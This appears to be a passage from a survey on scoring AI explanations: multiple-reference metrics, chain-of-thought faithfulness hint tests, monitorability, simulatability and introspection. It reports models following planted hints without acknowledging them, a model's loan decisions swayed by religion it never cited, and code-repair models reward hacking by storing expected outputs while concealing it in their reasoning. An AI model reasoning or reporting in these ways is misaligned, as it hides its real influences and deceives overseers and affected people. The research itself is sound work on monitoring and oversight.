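In another e-SNLI item, the premise is "Five girls and two guys are crossing an overpass" and the hypothesis is "The three men sit and talk about their lives". The label is contradiction, and one annotator's reason was "Three is not two." Another possible reason is that people crossing an overpass are not sitting down.

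Suppose the answer key has four references, three about the numbers and one about sitting. We can compute the F1 score on the reasons themselves, so that differences in wording don't affect it. A candidate that gives both reasons has a recall of 1 against any of the references, but a precision of ½, because each reference contains only one of the two reasons. Its F1 is therefore ⅔.

The table applies the three multiple-reference scores from the junk-mail example. Coverage here counts distinct reasons, not references.

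| Candidate | Each reference about numbers | Reference about sitting | Best match | Average match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Sitting only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Both reasons | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |

The average gives the numbers reason three times the score of the sitting reason only because more people wrote it. If one of those three people had mentioned sitting instead, each reason would have scored 0.5. The average therefore measures a reason's popularity as well as its correctness.

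Best-match scoring treats the two reasons equally. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) uses it for conversation because a valid reply needs to resemble only one of several valid replies. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) tried several ways of combining scores from model-based measures and found that taking the maximum was the only one that helped.

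But best match gives the fullest explanation the lowest score in the table. It also gives full marks for copying any one reference, even a wrong one. If one reference in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, 27% of items with three references have at least one wrong one. Extra references also give a candidate more chances to match one by luck, as extra descriptions did for PRISM.

Whether coverage rewards the fullest explanation depends on how it is defined. The 2019 dialogue paper defines it for systems that produce several outputs, as the average similarity between each reference and the output closest to it. A system that gives our two reasons as separate outputs scores 1, while one that puts both in a single explanation scores 0.67. With only one output, coverage equals average match.

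Counting distinct reasons avoids this problem, but someone has to group the references first. *On the Evaluation of Answer-Agnostic Paragraph-level Multi-Question Generation* (2022) matches each output to at most one reference, and each reference to at most one output, so that repetition earns no extra credit. But with our key, three paraphrases of "Three is not two" would still match three different references. Grouping also requires judgement. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) found that the measured diversity of scientific hypotheses depends on the rule for deciding when two are the same.

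False additions also don't lower coverage. A candidate that gives both reasons and falsely adds that the overpass is closed still gets 100%, so a grader needs to check precision too. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in generated reviews. Longer outputs that combined several reviewers' points matched any single review less densely but covered more of the panel's points.

### Comparing words and meanings

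Automatic scores have to compare the texts themselves, because nobody has listed the reasons each one gives. Camburu and colleagues compared the third human-written e-SNLI reason with the other two using BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and got a score of 22.5 out of 100. One model's reasons scored 22.4 against the same two references, but when the researchers read a sample where the model had chosen the right label, only 35% of its reasons were correct. Another model scored 27.6, higher than the human reasons, and 64% of its reasons were correct. A separate check of the human reasons had found an error rate of under 10%.

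One of the generated reasons had one wrong word out of 20, which hardly affects word overlap. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes automatic scoring against e-SNLI as unreliable because the wording varies so much, and notes that researchers instead compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

Model-based measures such as BERTScore can detect paraphrases, but they are not much better than word-overlap measures at scoring reasons. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images. BERTScore and METEOR, which allows some variation in wording, did best, but the highest correlation was only 0.293. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites earlier work in which BLEURT, a measure trained to predict human ratings, tracked those ratings distinctly better than BLEU. Measuring coverage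 also requires choosing a cut-off. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.8 to match hypotheses to references, and moving it would change how many references count as covered.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In tests by Salimi and colleagues on a benchmark called UNcommonsense, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest BERTScore, 89.9 compared with 88.4 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's explanations were preferred to crowd workers' explanations 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek's. Preference may also reflect plausibility, so this doesn't establish that GPT-5.4's explanations were more accurate.

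### A valid reason that nobody wrote

Combining the references differently does not help when a valid reason is missing from the key. If a valid reason occurs to one person in ten, three independent writers will all miss it 73% of the time, and ten will all miss it 35% of the time.

Language models can suggest more reasons, but they also give reasons for wrong labels. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, asked four models to explain each possible label for the VariErr items and let them decline if they could not justify a label. Three of the models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, and the fourth almost did. Human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per item.

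The models then rated how well their own reasons supported each label. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings averaged 0.85 when it rated the reasons one at a time, but only 0.65 when it rated them together. A reason's rating can therefore depend on what else the judge is reading. VariErr's second round has the same weakness, since its annotators read all the reasons for an item together. Still, a judge who is asked whether a reason supports the label can accept one that isn't on a fixed key, while matching against the key may exclude it.

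### Scoring hypotheses without a key

Open-ended problems make a complete key even less realistic. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, score sets of hypotheses without references, and Salimi and colleagues include the method in their survey. GEAR treats a hypothesis as a rule that gives an output for each input, and measures three things:

- **Consistency:** does the rule give the right output for every observation?
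- **Generality:** for what share of a fixed set of test inputs does the rule make a prediction?
- **Diversity:** how much do the predictions of the consistent rules differ?

Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 each give 1. "Reverse the digits" and "always answer 1" both fit these observations. A list of the three observations also fits, but it scores low on generality because it makes no predictions about other numbers.

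GEAR measures diversity in two ways. The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per test input. The second, β, is the average, over all pairs of rules, of 1 − (predictions they share / all the different predictions they make). With 12, 20 and 1,000 as test inputs, reversing the digits gives 21, 2 and 1, while "always answer 1" gives 1 each time. There are two different predictions for 12, two for 20 and one for 1,000, so γ is 5/3. The rules share one of these five predictions, so β is 0.8. "Divide the number by itself" would add no diversity, because it agrees with "always answer 1" on all three inputs.

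He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine language models, of which 17,835 were consistent with the observations. They report that scoring against a single answer marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. But "equally plausible" only means that the hypotheses fit the observations given so far. The two rules above are both good answers to "What could explain these observations?", but they disagree about 12, so at most one can be the correct answer to "What is the rule?" The two reasons in the overpass item, by contrast, can both be true.

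GEAR's diversity score is useful for finding hypotheses worth testing, but it is not evidence that any of them is true. When He and colleagues tested the consistent hypotheses on up to four hidden observations, more of them failed as the number of observations rose. On one benchmark, the hypotheses that passed all four tests still made about 1.5 different predictions per input.

These hypotheses were all computer programs, so their predictions were easy to check. He and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language makes it harder to work out what a hypothesis predicts and whether two hypotheses are equivalent. *Before the Action* (2026) instead uses criteria such as whether specific evidence supports a hypothesis and whether the set covers several distinct directions. It scores the whole set because a list of individually plausible hypotheses can still be narrow or repetitive.

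### Matching people's reasons is not faithfulness

The references in e-SNLI, LiveNLI and VariErr record why people think a label fits, but a model may choose the same label for another reason. Camburu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that never saw the premise still got 67% of the labels right, because some words in the hypothesis are associated with particular labels. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. If a model had learned to associate "sit" with contradictions, it could label the overpass item correctly without comparing any numbers and then write "Three is not two." That explanation would match a reference perfectly and be true of the sentences, but it would not explain the model's decision. Matching human reasons therefore measures plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and by itself does not establish the model's own reasons.

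A system's design can provide better evidence of whether a written reason determined the label. In one of Camburu and colleagues' systems, a classifier predicted the label and a separate component then generated a reason for it, so the label did not depend on the reason. In another, one network generated the reason and a second predicted the label from that reason alone, so the reason did determine the label, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

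Camburu and colleagues say that this gives more confidence that the system's correct labels have the right reasons behind them. But even the best version, with a BLEU score of 27.6, got only 64% for the correctness of its reasons, while 82% of its labels were right. Some correct labels therefore seem to have come from wrong or incomplete reasons. The second network may have used phrasing typical of each label as well as the content of the reasons.

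## Reasoning text that leaves out a hint

Researchers often can't tell which reasons in a written explanation influenced the model's answer, but they can plant a reason and check whether the explanation includes it. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they look for an acknowledgement of the hint in its chain of thought. This lets them score the explanation against something that probably influenced the answer, although the hint is only one of the possible influences.

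Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that models rarely mentioned the cues that had swayed them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

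### How the test works

*Lie to Me* repeats the test on 12 openly available models:

1. Ask each model 498 questions without a hint.
2. Ask them again with a hint. Every hint for a given question points to the same wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the responses in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The score is the fraction of switched answers that come with an acknowledgement. Step 3 is needed because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to report. But an unsure model might have switched even without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answers correctly. It also makes the questions open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

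The result also depends on which text the researchers check. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### One set of answers, three scores

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers:

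- **Keyword search:** 38 patterns look for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the texts as faithful.
- **Combined method:** texts that pass the keyword search are accepted, and a panel of three language models votes on the rest. It counted 82.6% as faithful.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** this model judged every text, asking whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

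The gap between the last two depends heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint | Switched answers | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Passed combined method only | Passed Claude only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| You chose this option before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
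| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

The professor hint tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or defer to people. Here the two classifiers barely agreed more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. (Young's keyword results for the separate hint types imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%, so the keyword search is harder to compare by hint.)

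The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked 1st out of 12 with the combined method, at 98.9%, but 7th with Claude as the classifier, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th to 3rd. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in 2025, scored 94.8% with the combined method and 74.8% with Claude. The increase from 39% has other possible causes too, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been updated.

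### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young gives the example of reasoning text that mentions the professor's preference for B, analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this text because it mentions the professor. Claude rejects it because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's view as incidental.

Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems closer to faithfulness, since the model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint. "I also arrive at B" reveals the hint but suggests, probably wrongly, that it made no difference. The text should fail only because the model's switch to B is evidence that the hint mattered. If the model had reached B independently, the text would be accurate and should pass.

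Different standards don't explain all the disagreement. In 722 cases, Claude accepted a text that the combined method rejected. The keyword search found nothing in these texts, and the panel voted against them using the same instructions as Claude. In one, a model wrote that an option best fitted the "expected format", which Claude took as an indirect reference to the answer in the metadata. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each text, which may have cut off some acknowledgements. Young had no human labels to check any of the classifiers against.

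### When a hint is only part of the cause

Suppose a model chooses B if the support for it reaches 0.6. A fact about chemistry contributes 0.4 and the professor's hint contributes 0.3, for a total of 0.7, so the model chooses B. Without the hint the total would be 0.4, and without the fact it would be 0.3, so both were necessary. Both warning signs were also necessary in the junk-mail example, whereas either of Marta's problems was enough for a refusal.

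A text that gives only the chemical fact is therefore true but incomplete. If the hint instead contributes 0.7 and the fact contributes nothing, the same text is a false explanation of the model's answer, even if the chemical fact is correct.

| Contributions | Reason given for choosing B | True of the model? | Complete? | Mentions the hint? | Gives the hint as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
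| Fact 0.4, hint 0.3 | The fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fact 0.4, hint 0.3 | The hint | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fact 0.4, hint 0.3 | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fact 0.4, hint 0.3 | The fact; the hint "made no difference" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fact 0, hint 0.7 | The fact | No | No | No | No |

The hint test gives the first and last texts the same mark, although only the last one is false. It also gives full marks to the second text, which leaves out the larger contribution. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method always scores 100% on this test if the model checking for acknowledgements makes no mistakes. But even a perfect score is not evidence that the other reasons in the text are true.

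Some evidence suggests that a hint's effect adds to a model's existing preference. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues asked three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for an option with probability *p*. When an option started with a probability between 10% and 90%, a hint from a given source added roughly the same amount to its log-odds on average, whatever the starting probability. Adding 1, for example, would raise 20% to 40% and 50% to 73%. The effect varied a lot between questions, and the results don't show the reasons for the model's original preference.

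A hint may also lead to an answer through the stated reasons. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes an experiment on reasoning texts that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers cut each text off at various points, removed the hint from the question and let the model continue. In general, the more of the original text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to bring up, and those choices led to the answer. Other models, including some that could easily answer the question themselves, often found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

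### Can a text be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argued in December 2025 that reasoning text can be faithful even when it leaves out a hint. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of texts as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then ran other tests on the texts that had failed.

One test replaced the text with three dots. A text passed if this changed the answer, which showed that the text had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed texts passed, and in one setting up to 60% did. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asked for an answer without any reasoning text. A text passed if forgetting any step changed the answer. For one Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way passed, whatever the dataset or hint.

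These tests help to separate a reason that contributed 0.4 from one that contributed nothing. But a text can affect the answer even if its reasons don't, because some texts state an answer before they end, and the dots replace that statement too. The forgetting test is more specific because it targets single steps, but it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning.

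Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would acknowledge the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 responses per question. If *n* of them follow the hint and *c* of those acknowledge it, the chance of at least one acknowledgement among *k* responses is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, a Gemma model reached almost 90%, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or hints that marked an option with black squares.

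Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many single responses are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and the flat results as evidence that they are not just picking out lucky responses. Chance could produce both patterns. A model that acknowledges a hint in a random 10% of its responses has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that does so in 0.1% has only a 1.6% chance. Also, someone who reads only one response doesn't benefit from an acknowledgement in another.

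Their strongest evidence comes from measuring separately two ways a hint can affect the answer. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning text the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question but insert the reasoning text the model wrote after seeing it. If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 30% when only the hint is added and 25% when only the reasoning text is replaced, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 15.

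With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the texts did not acknowledge the hint. The texts therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. The pattern was less consistent in larger models. In Qwen-3-32B, the text written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

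One weakness is the language model that judged whether texts acknowledged the hint. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained no wording from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### When the missing factor is the one that matters

An incomplete text can still be useless to an auditor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a loan approval task in which an applicant's religion influenced Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, but the model never cited religion. Instead, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response and as outweighed by good credit in another.

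The debt ratio may well have contributed to both decisions, but it can't explain why the model refused one applicant and approved the other, because it was the same for both. Religion explains the difference, and the text leaves it out. It is fair to call the text "true but incomplete", but that should not reassure an auditor who wants to know why the decisions differed.

Some researchers include this concern in their definition of faithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%), both of which could be omissions in an otherwise accurate text. The experts agreed closely, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding cases they could not resolve. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that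 nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts' agreement does not establish that their labels are correct.

Other researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can detect a particular behaviour from the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores faithfulness by how well the text helps to predict the model's other answers. If an intervention changes the answer without leaving a detectable sign in the text, the paper counts that against monitorability, whereas the same omission would count as unfaithful under the hint test.

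The research organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers may need only enough information to monitor a model, not a record of everything that influenced it. Dhoot tested 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so. When using a hint required a calculation, they gave the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without the hint. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, which a model may have to work out in writing, but less so for detecting bias, because reacting to an applicant's religion takes no calculation.

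Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that monitorability also needs its own evidence. In one of their studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning text had helped.

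In another study by the same researchers, models looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one reasoning step changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the step reflected the model's computation. A jury of three language models graded the analyses poorly, even when given the correct answers. It matched the human grades 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%.

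### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, May 2026) proposes a way to score reasoning texts without planting a hint. In a faithful response, information should flow from the prompt (*P*) to the chain of thought (*C*) and then to the answer (*A*), with none going directly from *P* to *A*. Jia and colleagues divide this into three requirements.

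| Property | Requirement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The text leaves little uncertainty about the answer: *H*(*A* given *C*) is low | How uncertain another model is about the answer after reading the text |
| Completeness | Once the text is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer: *I*(*P*; *A* given *C*) ≈ 0 | The prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity to small changes; lower is better |
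| Necessity | Changing the text changes the answer | The text's share of that sensitivity; higher is better |

They also tried measuring completeness and necessity by blocking the model's access to the prompt or the reasoning text while it produced the answer and recording how much the answer probabilities changed.

To check these measures, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the three measures in the table all favoured Qwen. However, the blocking measure of necessity favoured DeepSeek, and the blocking measure of completeness was unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

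This is weak support for the successful measures. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of getting the order right. The check also treats acknowledging the hint as the standard for faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

"Completeness" means something narrower here than covering everything that influenced the answer. In the partial-causes example, a text that gives only the chemical fact is incomplete in both senses if the hint adds its 0.3 directly to the answer. But if the hint changes what the model writes, and the text then determines the answer, the text could be sufficient, necessary and complete by Jia and colleagues' definitions without mentioning the hint. A loan text could pass in the same way if a reaction to someone's religion led the model to write a complaint about debt.

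*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a prompt contained a cue, most reasoning texts had no step that made an important difference to the outcome, not even one that mentioned the cue. A step that mentions the cue can still be true. For example, a model might choose B because the prompt said a professor favored it, and then write exactly that, even though writing it didn't affect the answer.

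The framework has been more useful for training. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair code, rewarding them for passing visible tests. The models often cheated by storing the expected outputs in a table, and after standard training their reasoning almost never disclosed this. An alternative called CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. Models trained this way still cheated, but their reasoning disclosed it much more often.

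In another experiment, they trained models on mathematics without hints and then tested them with wrong hints. Standard training and CoT Gradient produced models that followed the hints at similar rates. Models acknowledged the hints less often as standard training went on. With CoT Gradient, the share of reasoning texts that at least implicitly reflected the hint, among those where the model followed it, levelled off at around 90%. Neither method rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

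### Which question each score answers

| Score | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Does the text refer to the hint? | The text may wrongly deny that the hint mattered |
| Strict judge | Does the text give the hint as a reason? | The other reasons may have contributed nothing |
| Repeated attempts | Does the model acknowledge the hint at least once in *k* responses? | The response someone reads may leave it out |
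| Replacing the text with dots | Did the answer depend on having this text? | The stated conclusion may have mattered more than the reasons |
| Indirect effect | How much does the hint affect the answer through the text? | The text may never name the hint |
| Completeness of information flow | Does the prompt affect the answer other than through the text? | The text may omit what shaped its reasons |
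| Monitor accuracy | Can this monitor detect the behaviour? | The monitor may be relying on the answer alone |

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state which property they are claiming, which text they examined, and which steps in their argument they tested and which they assumed. Following this recommendation, Young would describe the 69.7% figure as the share of switched answers for which Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning text relied on the hint. Young would also say that the study assumed the hint caused each switch and did not test whether the other reasons were accurate.

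## What models report about their own decisions

A chain of thought comes before the answer, but people can also ask a model afterwards why it gave that answer. Researchers can score the reply without a reference explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They can also train a known fact into the model, such as how much it values high ceilings in a flat, and check whether the model reports it correctly.

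### Scoring explanations by prediction

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of the original question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. This would be a poor safety rule, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can predict that the model will refuse questions about bath bombs and answer questions about grenades.

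The test usually has two phases, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. In the first, a predictor (a person or another model) sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered one. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation and predicts again.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

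NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a predictor gets 80 of 100 altered questions right without the explanations and 86 with them. Errors fall from 20 to 14, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Explanations that don't change accuracy score 0%, and explanations that lower it get a negative score.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly built from real records on topics such as heart disease and income. The records in a pair differed in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models. It varied by topic from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

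Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

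Even true explanations can't always reach an NSG of 100%, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%. The measured NSG was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which is some evidence that they contain self-knowledge. But the replacements scored 28% to 33%, about nine tenths as much, so most of the gain doesn't require a model to report on itself. The replacements may often be true of both models, since models can reason alike, but a sensible rationale that merely happened to predict well would also score highly.

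### Two true explanations of one mistake

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for odd behaviour by language models, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

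Renaming either input alone also fixed most of the responses. The mistake therefore depended on both names, much as Marta's refusal under the AND rule depended on both problems. The explanations "the name 'max' misled the model" and "the name 'min' misled the model" are both true but incomplete.

Suppose a predictor assumes that whatever an explanation names is the only cause, and has to say whether each edit will fix most responses.

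| Explanation | Rename both | Rename "max" only | Rename "min" only | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" misled it | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed | 2 of 3 |
| "Min" misled it | Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | 2 of 3 |
| The two names together misled it | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 3 of 3 |
| The surrounding code misled it | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | 0 of 3 |
| *Correct responses after the edit* | *97%* | *83%* | *93%* | |

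The two partial explanations get equal scores even though they name different causes, because the test compares each with the model's behaviour rather than with a reference explanation. The test ranks the complete explanation first and the false one last.

However, the tie depends on which edits the test includes. If it included a second edit that changed only "max", the first explanation would get 3 out of 4 and the second 2 out of 4, although both would be as true as before. If the only edit renamed both inputs, all three true explanations would get full marks, and the scores would not show that two of them are incomplete.

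### When the predictor already knows

A true explanation scores nothing if the predictor learns nothing new from it. If a strong predictor gets 90 of 100 questions right both with and without the explanations, the NSG is 0%. If a weaker predictor improves from 60 to 80 with the same explanations, the NSG is 50%. Similarly, Alice's remark about Rome was useless to Bob if he already knew about her trip and the weather.

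In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar difference using yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker predictor model's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average, but a stronger one's by only 15 to 16. Human predictors improved too. The gains also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added background facts, for example, the stronger predictor already did well without an explanation, so it had little room to improve.

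Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour, using the results of the prompt edits as examples. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After training, the same explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation, and the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. A fall in a predictor's accuracy from 90% to 85% gives an NSG of −50%, so the choice of predictor can decide whether an explanation seems valuable or harmful.

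This result looks less favourable than that of Mayne and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Explaining a decision about a short patient record is probably easier than explaining a strange mistake in a long conversation with many possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that weak predictors may fail to use a largely correct explanation.

Predictors may also make little use of the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, which do tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a biography. Language models had to predict the classifiers' answers. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. But predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's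 answers. To do this, they must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong.

With that much shared knowledge, explanations made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another's listed words like "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both sets of explanations scored 0.712. A classifier could use both kinds of evidence, so both explanations could be true, but the tied score is no reason to believe either. Poché and colleagues note that small effects don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. The effects were clearest on a harder task with easily confused emotions.

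Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0" created another problem, because the best-scoring explanations then simply named the profession the classifier had chosen. They revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but not why the classifier had chosen it. Poché and colleagues recommend including such empty explanations in every test of this kind, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from leaking the label. Including deliberately false explanations would also help. If these leave the predictions unchanged, a low score for a true explanation reflects the predictor more than the explanation.

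### Preferences installed by training

Predictive tests don't require anyone to know why a model made a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instead gave models randomly chosen preferences. They invented 100 scenarios, each with a character who makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight from −100 to +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

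Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and +80 for ceiling height, and the flats are equal in every other way. The method scales each feature from 0 to 1.

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −36 + 24 = −12 |
| Flat B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −20 + 48 = 28 |

Macbeth chooses flat B. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, without showing the models the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

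In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 and .50. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the original models' reports correlated with them at only .10 and −.01. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own earlier choices, because those choices were in other conversations.

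Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not installed also improved, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. The best result they cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

Comparing a model's reports with its learned weights is better than comparing them with the intended ones, because a model that learned something slightly different should report what it learned. But correlation can be high even when the reported weights are wrong. If a model added 50 to every weight it reported, the correlation would still be 1, but it would report Macbeth's −40 for floor area as +10, implying that Macbeth prefers larger flats when it had learned the opposite. A grader should therefore also check the signs of the reported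 weights and the sizes of the errors.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A report is accurate if it matches the facts. It is grounded if the fact it describes causes the report, so that changing the fact would change the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training can produce accurate reports that are not grounded. Training a model to choose high ceilings might separately train it to say it likes them. They compare this to a person who correctly says they are using a mental shortcut, but only because they have read that most people use it.

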